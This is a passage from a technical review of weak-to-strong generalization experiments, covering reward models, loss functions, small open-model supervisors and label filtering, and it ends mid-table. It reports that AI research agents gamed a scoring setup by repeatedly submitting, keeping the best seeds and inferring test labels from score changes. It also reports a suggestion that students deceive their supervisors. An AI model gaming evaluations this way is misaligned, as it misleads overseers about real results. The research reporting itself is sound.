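Stopping each student at its most accurate point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, but finding that point requires true labels. The figure may also be a slight overestimate, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to exceed the real peak.

Overfitting to the supervisor makes the reward-modelling result somewhat worse, but the five points it accounts for are a small part of the missing PGR. On the language tasks, where students made two passes over the data, stopping at the best point raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end. Overfitting therefore did more harm on the tasks where weak supervision worked well, so it can't explain why reward models did so much worse than the language classifiers.

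### Finetuning on the response texts first

The most effective change that Burns and colleagues found for reward models was to finetune the student to predict the text of the responses in the comparison data, as in pretraining, before training it on the weak labels. The student saw every response, including those labellers ranked worst, but not which ones they preferred. This was meant to make the relevant distinctions more prominent in the model's internal representations, so that it would need to learn less from the weak labels. Earlier research had found a similar effect in a model trained only to predict the text of online reviews, which came to represent whether a review was positive or negative.

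This extra step also improves models that then train on true labels, so Burns and colleagues applied it to the ceiling model too. Comparing against the old ceiling would have exaggerated the improvement. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 points, and it also rose when both the supervisors and the students had the extra step.

With training stopped at the best point, the method brought PGR to about 30% to 40%, comparable to the naive results on language tasks and chess. Without true labels to choose the stopping point, a PGR of 20% to 30% is more realistic.

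One weakness of this result is that people or stronger models may have written some of the responses. A student that learns to predict those responses could pick up abilities that came from neither its pretraining nor its weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the experiment using only responses from weaker models.

### GPT-2 and Pythia on harmlessness data

Researchers outside OpenAI tested reward modelling with supervisors of GPT-2 size or smaller in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They used CAI-Harmless, a public dataset that pairs a preferred and a rejected response to each user prompt, and drew three random sets of 4,000 pairs. They trained the supervisors and ceiling models on the first set with true labels, trained the students on the second with the supervisors'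 weak labels, and tested on the third. The models were the four sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of Pythia, an open model family, from 70 million to one billion parameters.

After training on true labels, the smallest supervisors performed far above chance. GPT-2-Base picked the preferred response in 90.95% of test pairs, and Pythia-70M in 92.45%. With 4,000 test pairs, the standard error of these scores is less than half a percentage point. The models' confidence differed from their accuracy by only 4 to 5 percentage points on average.

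GPT-2-Base's labels are so accurate that the student has little room to improve on them. GPT-2-Base would mislabel about 360 of the 4,000 pairs it passes to the student, and even a perfect student could beat it by only 9 points. A student's accuracy could fall much further than that. When Yao and colleagues trained the students for more epochs, or passes over the data, the students' accuracy declined towards the supervisor's. GPT-2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-2-Base, ended up less accurate than its supervisor.

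Yao and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's capacity to fit the weak labels too closely. But a student can only do worse than its supervisor if it also makes mistakes that the supervisor does not. Some of those extra mistakes probably come from ordinary memorisation, because the student makes repeated passes over only 4,000 pairs. The decline in OpenAI's experiment happened within one pass, so its cause was at least partly different.

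*Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports the usual gain with a single pass, as students outperformed their supervisors in most cases. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on the same dataset with the same split sizes, and added OPT students with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. Their results support the finding that very small supervisors can be useful, but the evidence is limited because they ran each experiment only once and the two studies share several authors, the dataset and the GPT-2 models.

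Yang and colleagues also examined the pairs that a student misjudged but its ceiling model, the same large model trained on true labels, judged correctly. With larger students, more of these errors fell on pairs where the ceiling model was confident of the right answer and the supervisor was not. Yang and colleagues raise the possibility that the students deceive their supervisors by exploiting what the supervisors do not know, but they acknowledge that they cannot separate this from the effect of wrong labels. They count any pair the supervisor gets wrong as one it does not know, so a student that simply copied its supervisor's errors would produce many such cases.

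Results were worse when Yang and colleagues did not use a separate reward model. They used SimPO, which trains a language model to be more likely to write preferred responses than rejected ones, and scores each response by the average log-probability the model gives its words. Students of GPT-2-Base and GPT-2-Medium did worse than their supervisors, and using better supervisors did not reliably fix this.

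Any of several differences between this experiment and reward modelling could explain the loss. The student receives hard labels instead of soft ones. Before training on the pairs, it also learns to write the responses that the supervisor chose, whereas OpenAI's preparatory step used all the responses and so did not depend on the supervisor's judgement. The supervisors were also trained with SimPO, so their accuracy may have been well below the 91% that GPT-2-Base reached as a reward model.

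### Forward and reverse KL

If students learn too much from unreliable labels, a different loss function might reduce the damage. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, tested this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. If the supervisor gives the second response a probability of w and the student gives it s, the two versions are

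forward KL = w log(w/s) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − s))

reverse KL = s log(s/w) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − w))

Naive finetuning minimises forward KL, because ordinary cross-entropy differs from it only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student. Forward KL heavily penalises a student for giving almost no probability to an answer that has some probability under the supervisor. Reverse KL heavily penalises a student for favouring an answer that has very low probability under the supervisor, but the penalty is smaller when the supervisor's probabilities are more even.

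The two losses have different gradients with respect to the student's score difference, d_s. The gradient is s − w for forward KL and s(1 − s)(d_s − d_w) for reverse KL, where d_w is the supervisor's score difference. The table gives both gradients for four cases.

| Student's probability | Weak label | Pull under forward KL | Pull under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
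| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.74 |

When the student is already confident, reverse KL reduces the influence of labels that disagree with it, much as OpenAI's confidence loss does. When the student is undecided, a confident label influences it more than it would under forward KL. This helps if the supervisor's confident labels are mostly right but does more damage if they are wrong, and Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise.

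Both losses are lowest when the student matches the supervisor exactly, so reverse KL still rewards imitation. It mainly changes what the student learns before reaching that match. Reverse cross-entropy, a related loss, is lowest when the student is completely certain of whichever response the supervisor favours, even if the weak label gives that response a probability of only 0.6.

Yao and colleagues compared the losses on CAI-Harmless and on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. Each set again had 4,000 pairs, the students trained for one pass over the data, and the results are averages over three runs. Four sizes of GPT-2 give six combinations of a smaller supervisor and a larger student, or 12 settings across the two datasets.

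Reverse KL produced a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12 settings. With the reverse losses, students matched or beat their smaller supervisors in 10 settings and did worse in the other two. For Pythia, the advantage of the reverse losses nearly disappeared. They did better in 7 of 12 settings, about what chance would produce. Yao and colleagues suggest that Pythia supervisors make fewer errors, which leaves less for the loss to correct.

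They also combined the losses with OpenAI's confidence loss in GPT-2 models on CAI-Harmless, giving the student's own predictions a weight of only 0.2. This helped modestly, and the version with reverse cross-entropy performed consistently better than the one with ordinary cross-entropy. OpenAI had found no benefit from the confidence loss for reward models, so its value on this task may depend on the data or on the weight given to the student's predictions.

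Reverse KL helped GPT-2 students on both datasets, even though the two differ greatly in difficulty. Le and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, on almost 58,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and it reached only 69.5%. Pythia-70M scored 92.5% on CAI-Harmless with a fourteenth of the parameters and 4,000 pairs. Yao and colleagues used only single-turn conversations, so their helpfulness pairs may have been somewhat easier, but GPT-2-Base is unlikely to have come close to the 91% it scored on CAI-Harmless.

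Both datasets leave little room for improvement. On CAI-Harmless, the tiny supervisor already labels nearly every pair correctly. On the helpfulness data, Le and colleagues' supervisor gets three pairs in ten wrong, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained on true labels scores only 72.6%.

### Billion-parameter supervisors and unfamiliar preferences

Le and colleagues cover a wider range of preference data, though their supervisors are larger than GPT-2-Base. Llama-3.2-1B supervised Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-1.7B supervised Qwen3-8B. The students trained for three passes over the weak labels, and the scores are averages over three runs. The table gives the results of naive finetuning on the three helpfulness datasets, with each model tested on the same kind of data it trained on.

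| Dataset | Supervisor | Supervisor accuracy | Student | Ceiling | Absolute gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Llama-3.2-1B | 74.03% | 75.74% | 79.34% | 1.71 | 32% |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness | Llama-3.2-1B | 69.47% | 72.60% | 72.64% | 3.13 | 99% |
| UltraFeedback | Llama-3.2-1B | 74.94% | 76.68% | 77.31% | 1.74 | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Qwen3-1.7B | 75.74% | 72.68% | 79.23% | −3.06 | −88% |
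| HH-RLHF helpfulness | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.05% | 71.50% | 71.31% | 0.45 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen3-1.7B | 76.97% | 76.56% | 77.43% | −0.41 | −89% |

On three harmlessness datasets, the Llama student gained between 1.0 and 4.9 points, while the Qwen student ranged from a 0.5-point loss to a 1.5-point gain. Across the 12 combinations, naive finetuning beat the supervisor nine times and fell short three times, always with Qwen. Some of these differences are too small to trust. The HelpSteer3 test set has only 915 pairs, so the standard error of a single score is about 1.4 points. The PGR values for the Qwen models are even less reliable, because on some datasets the ceiling is less than half a point above the supervisor.

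The study mainly tested whether gains carry over to other preference datasets. The supervisor and student were trained on one dataset, then tested on another that covers the same general quality, such as helpfulness. In the Llama family, students still outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied a lot. After training on UltraFeedback, the student beat its supervisor by 5.8 points on HelpSteer3 but by only 0.6 points on the HH-RLHF helpfulness data.

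One of these tests includes a supervisor that scored close to chance. Llama-3.2-1B, after training on HelpSteer3, scored 53.0% on the HH-RLHF helpfulness data, and its student scored 54.4%. The student was trained on the supervisor's labels for HelpSteer3 pairs, which are right about 74% of the time, so this result does not show what happens when a student learns from near-random labels. The supervisor's accuracy on HelpSteer3 did not transfer to the new data. Even the 8-billion-parameter model trained on true HelpSteer3 labels reached only 61.0% there.

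Le and colleagues separate these two sources of difficulty by comparing each student with a large model trained on true labels from the test dataset. On unfamiliar data, the students scored 6.4 points lower than that model on average. Training on a different dataset, even with true labels, accounts for 5.2 of those points, and the weak labels for only about 1.2. For supervisors of this quality, the mismatch between datasets matters much more than the errors in the labels.

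### Why the gains are small

Burns and colleagues list why reward modelling differs from their language tasks as an open question. At least four explanations are plausible, and the experiments test some much better than others.

People often disagree about which response is better, so some of the supposedly true labels are effectively random. Random errors in the test labels can't produce the low PGR by themselves, however. If a share e of the test labels is flipped at random, a model with a real accuracy of a will have a measured accuracy of e + (1 − 2e)a. This shrinks every difference between two models by the same factor, which cancels out in the PGR. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling have real accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, and a fifth of the test labels are flipped. Their measured accuracies will be 62%, 68% and 74%. The student's gain drops from 10 points to 6, but the PGR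 is 50% in both cases.

Noise could still matter because it also affects the labels that train the supervisor and the ceiling model, and because human errors are not purely random. If labellers favour long answers, for instance, a model that has learned to favour them too will score higher on the test. None of these studies varied the amount of noise in the human preferences or had people relabel the pairs, so this explanation remains largely untested.

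A low ceiling is also an incomplete explanation, because it limits the absolute gain, but PGR already accounts for the ceiling. In Le and colleagues' experiments, the ceiling was at most 5.3 points above the supervisor, and the PGR of naive students ranged from below −80% to far above 100%, whereas OpenAI's results were consistently low. No experiment has raised the ceiling on a preference task while keeping everything else the same.

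Researchers have tested overfitting more directly, and it clearly contributes. The evidence includes the 5 points of PGR in OpenAI's experiment, the decline of GPT-2-XL, and a test by Le and colleagues. In that test, stopping early based on a validation set raised the Llama student's gain on HelpSteer3 from 1.7 to 2.5 points, but it did not turn the Qwen student's loss on the same data into a gain. In each case where training stopped at a better point, most of the shortfall remained.

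The best-supported explanation is that the student does not represent the task in a form that weak labels can easily bring out. Finetuning on the response texts gives the student no information about preferences, yet it raised PGR by more than ideal stopping did. The explanation also fits the contrast with the language tasks, which a large model can often do when given a few examples. Which response labellers would prefer is a vaguer question than whether a science answer is correct, and a weak supervisor's labels may fit several interpretations of that question about equally well.

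Le and colleagues provide further evidence with their method ANCHOR, which adds a penalty while the student trains on weak labels to keep its internal representations of the responses close to those of the original pretrained model. The penalty raised the Llama student's gain on HelpSteer3 from 1.7 to 3.6 points and turned the Qwen student's loss of 3.1 points into a gain of 0.3. Limiting the number of trainable parameters or moving the student's weights partway back to their pretrained values did not work as well.

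They then trained linear classifiers on the Llama students' representations, using true HelpSteer3 labels. The classifiers were 4.1 points more accurate on HelpSteer3, and 4.9 points more accurate on the HH-RLHF helpfulness data, when the students had been trained with the penalty than without it. Training on weak labels without the penalty had apparently made some useful information harder to extract. Even with the penalty, the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 did worse than its supervisor on the HH-RLHF helpfulness data.

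OpenAI's method changes the student's representations before the student sees any weak labels, and ANCHOR protects them while the student learns from those labels. Both methods improved the results, so representation is probably a large part of the problem. But Le and colleagues did not use GPT-2-sized supervisors, and they caution that a shift in representations may not be the only reason for poor transfer. The main alternative explanation for OpenAI's result is still possible leakage from responses by stronger writers. The experiments with GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen do not include the control that Burns and colleagues proposed, in which only weaker models write the responses.

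## Experiments with openly available small models

Researchers outside OpenAI have repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with models that anyone can download, on classification tasks and on tasks where the student writes out a solution. In nearly all of these experiments, a supervisor with fewer than a billion parameters produced a student better than itself. The gain varied widely between tasks, even where the supervisor was about equally accurate, and some students would have done better if the supervisor had not trained them.

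The table gives results for students trained on unfiltered weak labels. Lang and colleagues used GPT-2 to supervise Qwen-14B, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran the experiments with Qwen3 models. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 student on a small model's written solutions to mathematics problems. The last column compares the trained student with the same model before training, where that figure is available.

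| Task | Supervisor (accuracy) | Student | Absolute gain | PGR | Change from untrained student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | GPT-2 (64.7%) | Qwen-14B | 13.2 | 46% | – |
| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | GPT-2 (67.2%) | Qwen-14B | 4.8 | 21% | – |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | GPT-2 (64.9%) | Qwen-14B | 1.0 | 4% | – |
| Five multiple-choice sets | Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-1.7B | 21.4 | 96% | +4.9 |
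| Five multiple-choice sets | Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-14B | 33.4 | 97% | +6.6 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-14B | 31.2 | 95% | +38.1 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-0.5B (32.2%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 19.8 | 41% | −8.2 |
| Olympiad problems | Qwen2.5-0.5B (9.8%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 6.5 | 20% | −9.3 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | Qwen2.5-0.5B (9.9%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.9 | 60% | +13.2 |
| AMC (school competition) | Qwen2.5-0.5B (22.5%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.5 | 36% | −5.0 |

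On the multiple-choice sets, most of the student's large gain over its supervisor existed before training. The supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, answered the questions without any finetuning on true labels. The student, Qwen3-14B, scored 79.4% before training, nearly 27 points higher, and training added only 6.6 points. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore replace PGR with a measure that starts from the untrained student's accuracy. By this measure, training on weak labels gave 87% of the improvement that training on true labels gave.

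### GPT-2 as a supervisor

Burns and colleagues released code for the classification part of their study, set up for four sizes of GPT-2 and for Qwen models with 1.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They describe it as "not well tested" and note that its settings differ from those in the study. In their experience, it gives qualitatively similar results when the models differ greatly in size and the experiment is repeated with several random seeds. The repository includes plots of the expected results for two datasets. Its plotting code leaves a pair of models out of the PGR calculation if the supervisor outscored the ceiling. This avoids meaningless ratios, but when two models are almost equally good, it tends to keep the cases in which the supervisor happened to score low, which makes the student look better than it is.

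The first example in the instructions uses GPT-2 to supervise GPT-2-medium, without a large difference in size or several seeds. The beginner's tutorial ran this pair once, and the student gained half a point. That is weak evidence, because a second copy of GPT-2 also gained 0.2 points from the first copy's labels.

Lang and colleagues used the same code with GPT-2 as the supervisor and a student over a hundred times its size. GPT-2's accuracy was almost the same on all three tasks, between 64.7% and 67.2%, yet the student gained 13 points on SciQ, 5 on CosmosQA and 1 on BoolQ. Neither the supervisor's size nor its accuracy can explain the differences in the student's gains.

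Repeating the experiment with Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, which was 12 to 19 points more accurate than GPT-2, hardly changed PGR on SciQ (45%) or CosmosQA (21%). Absolute gains on those two tasks fell because the better supervisor left less room for improvement. PGR was clearly lower with the smaller supervisor on only one of the three tasks, BoolQ, where it was 4% with GPT-2 and 18% with Qwen-1.8B.

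GPT-2 may have learned very little about BoolQ. About 62% of the answers in the public dataset are "yes", and Lang and colleagues describe balancing the classes only for multiple-choice datasets, which BoolQ is not. If they left it unbalanced, always answering "yes" would score about 62%, and GPT-2, at 64.9%, would be a near-chance supervisor. GPT-2 scores almost the same on SciQ, but the classes there are balanced, so its score is 15 points above guessing.

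The results with corrected training losses fit this reading. Lang and colleagues tried five alternatives to naive finetuning. With Qwen-1.8B's labels, all five improved the BoolQ student, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. With GPT-2's labels, four made it worse and the fifth, reverse KL, added 0.4 points. Most of these losses rely on the student having learned the task.

Lang and colleagues' own method did better. They trained a classifier to predict whether the large student model already answers a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the student reached 83.3% on SciQ, 75.1% on CosmosQA and 68.6% on BoolQ, where it still recovered only 15% of the gap. The classifier needs true labels, though they can come from a different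 dataset.

### EleutherAI's 21 datasets

Three tasks are too few to tell whether SciQ or BoolQ is more typical. EleutherAI tested many more, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, which is 16 times as large. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where the supervisor left room for improvement.

EleutherAI computed PGR from AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A positive PGR in AUC doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy, because a student can rank items well and still misclassify many of them if its classification threshold is badly placed. The default training also included the confidence loss, so this is not strictly a result for naive finetuning.

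In a direct comparison, the confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. The difference was not significant in EleutherAI's tests, which also take into account its size on each dataset (p = .135 for a t-test and .079 for a Wilcoxon signed-rank test). The win count alone is stronger evidence, since a fair coin lands heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses only 1.3% of the time. These results could both hold if the confidence loss helped a little on most datasets and hurt more on some of the other five. That would make it unattractive to someone who can't check the result against true labels.

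The weak effect is consistent with OpenAI's much larger one. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on OpenAI's scale, assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that pretraining compute grows with the square of model size. In that range, the confidence loss also had little effect in OpenAI's experiments. By the same estimate, the supervisor, Qwen1.5 0.5B, would be about as small as OpenAI's smallest supervisors, but the student, Llama 3 8B, would have had over 60,000 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4.

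EleutherAI tried several other ways to make the student rely less on the supervisor's errors:

- Relabelling: the trained student labelled the training data again, and a fresh copy of the large model learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.
- Probes: trained on the pretrained student's activations to predict the weak labels, these did poorly on many datasets, both as classifiers and as a source of new labels, though they occasionally beat the finetuned student.
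- Filtering: the student trained without the weak labels that a probe most strongly disagreed with, usually a tenth of the data. This also did worse than ordinary training.
- Other losses: one pushed the student towards confident predictions without rounding them, and another skipped the examples it was already sure about. Neither was convincingly better than cross-entropy.

EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. It also cautions that its negative results may not apply to larger models.

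### Learning from written solutions

A written solution gives a student hundreds of words to copy, along with the supervisor's style, habits and any faulty steps, while a yes-or-no label gives it very little. Yuan and colleagues had a half-billion-parameter model, already trained in mathematics by reinforcement learning, write one solution to each training problem. They then trained the student, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, to reproduce these solutions.

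On all four mathematics tests in the table, the student beat its supervisor. On three of them it also fell below its own untrained score. On MATH it went from 60.2% to 52.0%, a loss too large to put down to chance on 500 problems. The AMC result is much less certain, since that test has only 40 problems and a five-point loss is two of them. Minerva is the exception, with a gain of 13 points over the untrained model. PGR is positive in all four cases all the same. (Yuan and colleagues use the student after reinforcement learning as the ceiling, so their PGR is not quite the standard one.)

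The loss disappeared with a somewhat larger supervisor. When trained on solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 59.0% on MATH, the same student reached 71.2%. A student trained only on solutions with wrong final answers still reached 70.2%, so wrong answers were not the main obstacle in that case. Yuan and colleagues conclude that well-structured reasoning matters more in a supervisor than size or accuracy. Their comparison of supervisors with and without reasoning training supports this, but the loss with the half-billion-parameter supervisor suggests that a supervisor can still be too small or too inaccurate to help.

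Filtering helped the smallest supervisor far more. When the student was trained only on solutions that reached the correct answer, its MATH score rose to 69.2%, and it also beat its untrained score on the other three tests. But the filter needs the true answers, so this is no longer purely weak supervision.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise describes direct imitation of weaker models as ineffective and harmful to abilities the student already has. Its method compares two small models, one better at the task than the other, and applies the difference between them to the student's original predictions. The student then learns what improved the small model without dropping to that model's level.

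The difference in size between supervisor and student also seems to matter more for written responses than for classification. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), where students learn to write responses that people prefer, a 7-billion-parameter student improved much more with a supervisor of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion parameters. This resembles the pattern in OpenAI's chess experiment. But the larger supervisor is presumably also better, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the size difference from the effect of supervisor quality. The same problem affects Yao and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 reward models, where students improved with more capable supervisors.

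### What the supervisor knows and the student doesn't

The supervisor's knowledge may overlap with the student's more on some tasks than on others, which could explain why one task yields a gain of 13 points and another only 1 when the supervisor is equally accurate on both. Goel, Strüber and colleagues tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They trained 12 pairs of models on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks, using supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters and students with 7 to 9 billion.

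Before training, they measured how similar the supervisor and the student were on each task:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were unrelated. Suppose one model is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the other on 75%. They would both be right on 52.5% of questions and both wrong on 7.5%, so the expected agreement is 60%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of single answers.

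The more similar the two models were, the less the student improved on its initial accuracy, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation arises because a student that starts far below its finetuned supervisor has more to gain and also tends to disagree with it more. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant but accounts for only about an eighth of the remaining variation.

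On average, supervisors scored 79.2%, and training raised the students from 75.1% to 82.5%, against a ceiling of 86.3%. The students therefore beat their supervisors by 3.3 points, a PGR of about 46%. Goel and colleagues also examined the questions on which the supervisor and the ceiling model disagreed. The student answered 71.9% correctly when only the ceiling model was right and 42.2% when only the supervisor was right. Goel and colleagues attribute the 42.2% to knowledge the student gained from the supervisor.

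Some of that 42.2% could come from something other than the supervisor, because the ceiling model is a single training run, and a second run on true labels would also get right some of the examples the first run got wrong. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much the student learned from the supervisor. Goel and colleagues are also cautious about claiming cause and effect, since nobody has a way to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

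The relationship can't hold for near-chance supervisors. A supervisor that guesses at random has a similarity of about zero with any student, but the student can't learn anything from it. Low similarity helps only if the supervisor is right about some things the student gets wrong.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) explains the student's gains by training examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can recognise, and a harder one that only the student can. The supervisor uses the easy pattern to label these overlapping examples correctly. From those labels, the student can learn to use the harder pattern on examples where the easy one is missing. In experiments that varied the share of overlapping examples, the student generally improved more when the share was larger. On this account, a tiny supervisor is useful as long as its few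 reliable labels fall on examples that also contain the harder pattern.

### Learning which labels to trust

If only some of a tiny supervisor's labels are useful, one remedy is to select those and train on them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used their activation-based filter, called a trust function, outside chess. For the multiple-choice questions, they trained it on one benchmark, MMLU, and applied it to five others, so it needed no true labels from the tasks the students were learning.

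Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest supervisor, answered 52.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, about twice the guessing level, and the filter selected labels that were 98% correct. The 14-billion-parameter student reached 87.1% with these labels and 87.0% with true ones. Unfiltered labels had already brought it to 86.0%, so there was little left to gain. The filter made a bigger difference in the OLMo2 family. Unfiltered labels from OLMo2-1B, which had an accuracy of 43.1%, raised a 13-billion-parameter student only from 73.8% to 74.7%. With filtered labels the student reached 80.9%, almost the same as with true labels (81.2%).

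The least accurate supervisor was a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 4.3% of problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A 4-billion-parameter student rose from 10.9% on the same test to 19.6% with the supervisor's unfiltered labels, 22.0% with filtered labels and 22.9% with true ones. The supervisor's labels were more accurate than its AIME score suggests, because they were for problems from a different collection, and 69% of those that passed the filter were correct. In this experiment the student learned by reinforcement, writing its own solutions and earning a reward when its answer matched the label. Such training can improve a model's mathematics even when the rewards are unreliable, so part of the gain may have little to do with the supervisor.

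The trust function worked on new benchmarks in the same format but deteriorated when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also can't find correct labels unless the supervisor produces some. Qwen3-0.6B's activations evidently carry a good deal of information about when its answers are right, but those of a supervisor that guesses on every question would carry no such information.

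Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student using Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat's judgments of pairs of chat responses. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% within another five days. Better methods could therefore still close most of the gap on this task, contrary to EleutherAI's suggestion that ordinary training already achieves nearly all the possible gains.

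One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 93%, suggests that a supervisor may need to contribute little. It first searches the student's activations, without any labels, for a direction that separates the better responses from the worse ones. The search doesn't establish which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. A near-chance supervisor could be enough for that step. If the direction were perfect and 10,000 labels were independently right 52% of the time, about 5,200 would favor the correct end, with a standard deviation of about 50. Later steps use the weak labels again, to weight the examples and as training targets, and a near-chance supervisor could still do harm there.

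The 97% figure needs some caution. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some of them tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best, or worked out test labels from changes in the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries. It also reports a better test, in which the researchers applied two of the methods to new tasks. The best method reached a PGR of 94% in mathematics and 47% in judging code. The other reached 75% in mathematics but made performance worse on code, where it relied on initial predictions that the student made poorly. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was half a point and within the noise.

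### Narrow size ranges, few repeats and familiar questions

All of these experiments have a much smaller gap between supervisor and student than OpenAI's widest. The student is 8 times the size of the supervisor in Wen and colleagues' work, 16 times in EleutherAI's and at most about 23 times in Uzunoğlu and colleagues'. Lang and colleagues' pair of GPT-2 and Qwen-14B has the widest gap, a difference in compute of roughly 13,000 times by EleutherAI's rule of thumb, whereas OpenAI's models span a factor of ten million. If gains fade only when the student is vastly larger than its supervisor, the decline could easily go unnoticed in the open experiments.

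Small differences are also hard to trust. Lang and colleagues report one accuracy for each setting, with no margin of error, although the instructions for the code they used recommend running several seeds. The gap between 13 points on SciQ and 1 on BoolQ is probably real, but the 0.4 points that reverse KL added on BoolQ could be due to chance.

As with OpenAI's language tasks, the students may have seen many of these public benchmarks in pretraining. GPT-2 is older than BoolQ and CosmosQA, so it can't have seen either, but Qwen-14B came out years after both. Familiarity is not enough to produce a large gain, since the gain on BoolQ was only one point. Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose chess for their closer analysis partly to avoid this problem, and Wen and colleagues checked that models could not solve their tasks by recalling memorised pretraining data.

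The published record probably makes weak supervision look more reliable than it is. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish what worked and leave out promising ideas that failed. EleutherAI is unusual in having published a list of modifications that failed. An experiment in which a near-chance supervisor taught a student nothing would be easy to run but hard to publish, so the lack of published examples is only weak evidence that such failures are rare.

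## When the supervisor gives nearly every example the same label

Accuracy doesn't measure how a supervisor divides its labels between the classes. A supervisor that is 52% accurate on a balanced yes-or-no task might answer "yes" to half of the examples or to nearly all of them. A capable student can learn the task almost perfectly if the labels are evenly divided, but it may learn only to answer "yes" every time if they are skewed.

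### How a model ends up with one answer

A model that cannot tell two classes apart still has a best strategy under cross-entropy. If it gives every example the same probability p of "yes", and a share π of its training labels are "yes", its average loss is

−π log p − (1 − π) log(1 − p)

If a model gives every question the same probability of "yes", its loss is lowest when that probability equals the share of "yes" answers. On BoolQ, that share is about 0.62, so such a model gives every question a probability of about 0.62 and its hard label is always "yes".

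On a balanced task, the best constant prediction is 0.5, so small deviations from it decide the hard labels. Suppose a supervisor's probabilities average 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.006. About 95% of them are above 0.5, so about 95% of the examples get the same hard label. If the average were 0.50, the same variation would split the labels evenly. A supervisor that has learned almost nothing can therefore produce either skewed or balanced labels, with an accuracy near 50% in both cases.

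A model can also give every example the same label because its training failed, even on a task it can learn. Bui and Wang (2026) call this a collapsed state in *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*. They finetuned RoBERTa-large, which has about 350 million parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B on true labels, using ten random seeds for each setting. One method they tested was focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies confidently. With this loss, all ten Llama runs on BoolQ collapsed and scored exactly 62.17%. The same model averaged 73.98% with ordinary finetuning, so it was able to learn the task.

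Ordinary finetuning sometimes collapses too. RoBERTa-large averaged 83.20% on BoolQ with a standard deviation of 7.39 points. One collapsed run at 62.17% and nine runs near 85.5% would produce those figures. Bui and Wang attribute such failures to gradients that cancel out. When a model predicts the more common class for a whole batch, the gradients from the examples it gets right oppose those from the examples it gets wrong, so the model barely changes. In a failed run they examined, these two gradients pointed in opposing directions in 90% of training steps.

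Balancing the dataset does not fully prevent this, because random batches can still be uneven. In batches of 32 drawn from balanced data, splits of 19 to 13 or worse are common. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) also attributes failed runs to optimisation problems, after finding that they got stuck at a trivial training loss. Neither study involved weak labels, but both suggest that a supervisor that gives only one label is not necessarily too small for the task. Retraining it with another random seed might fix the problem.

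### Two supervisors with the same accuracy

To calculate what a student learns from skewed labels, suppose half the examples belong to class 1 and half to class 0, weak labels are plentiful, and the student can tell the two classes apart perfectly. Two supervisors provide hard labels.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
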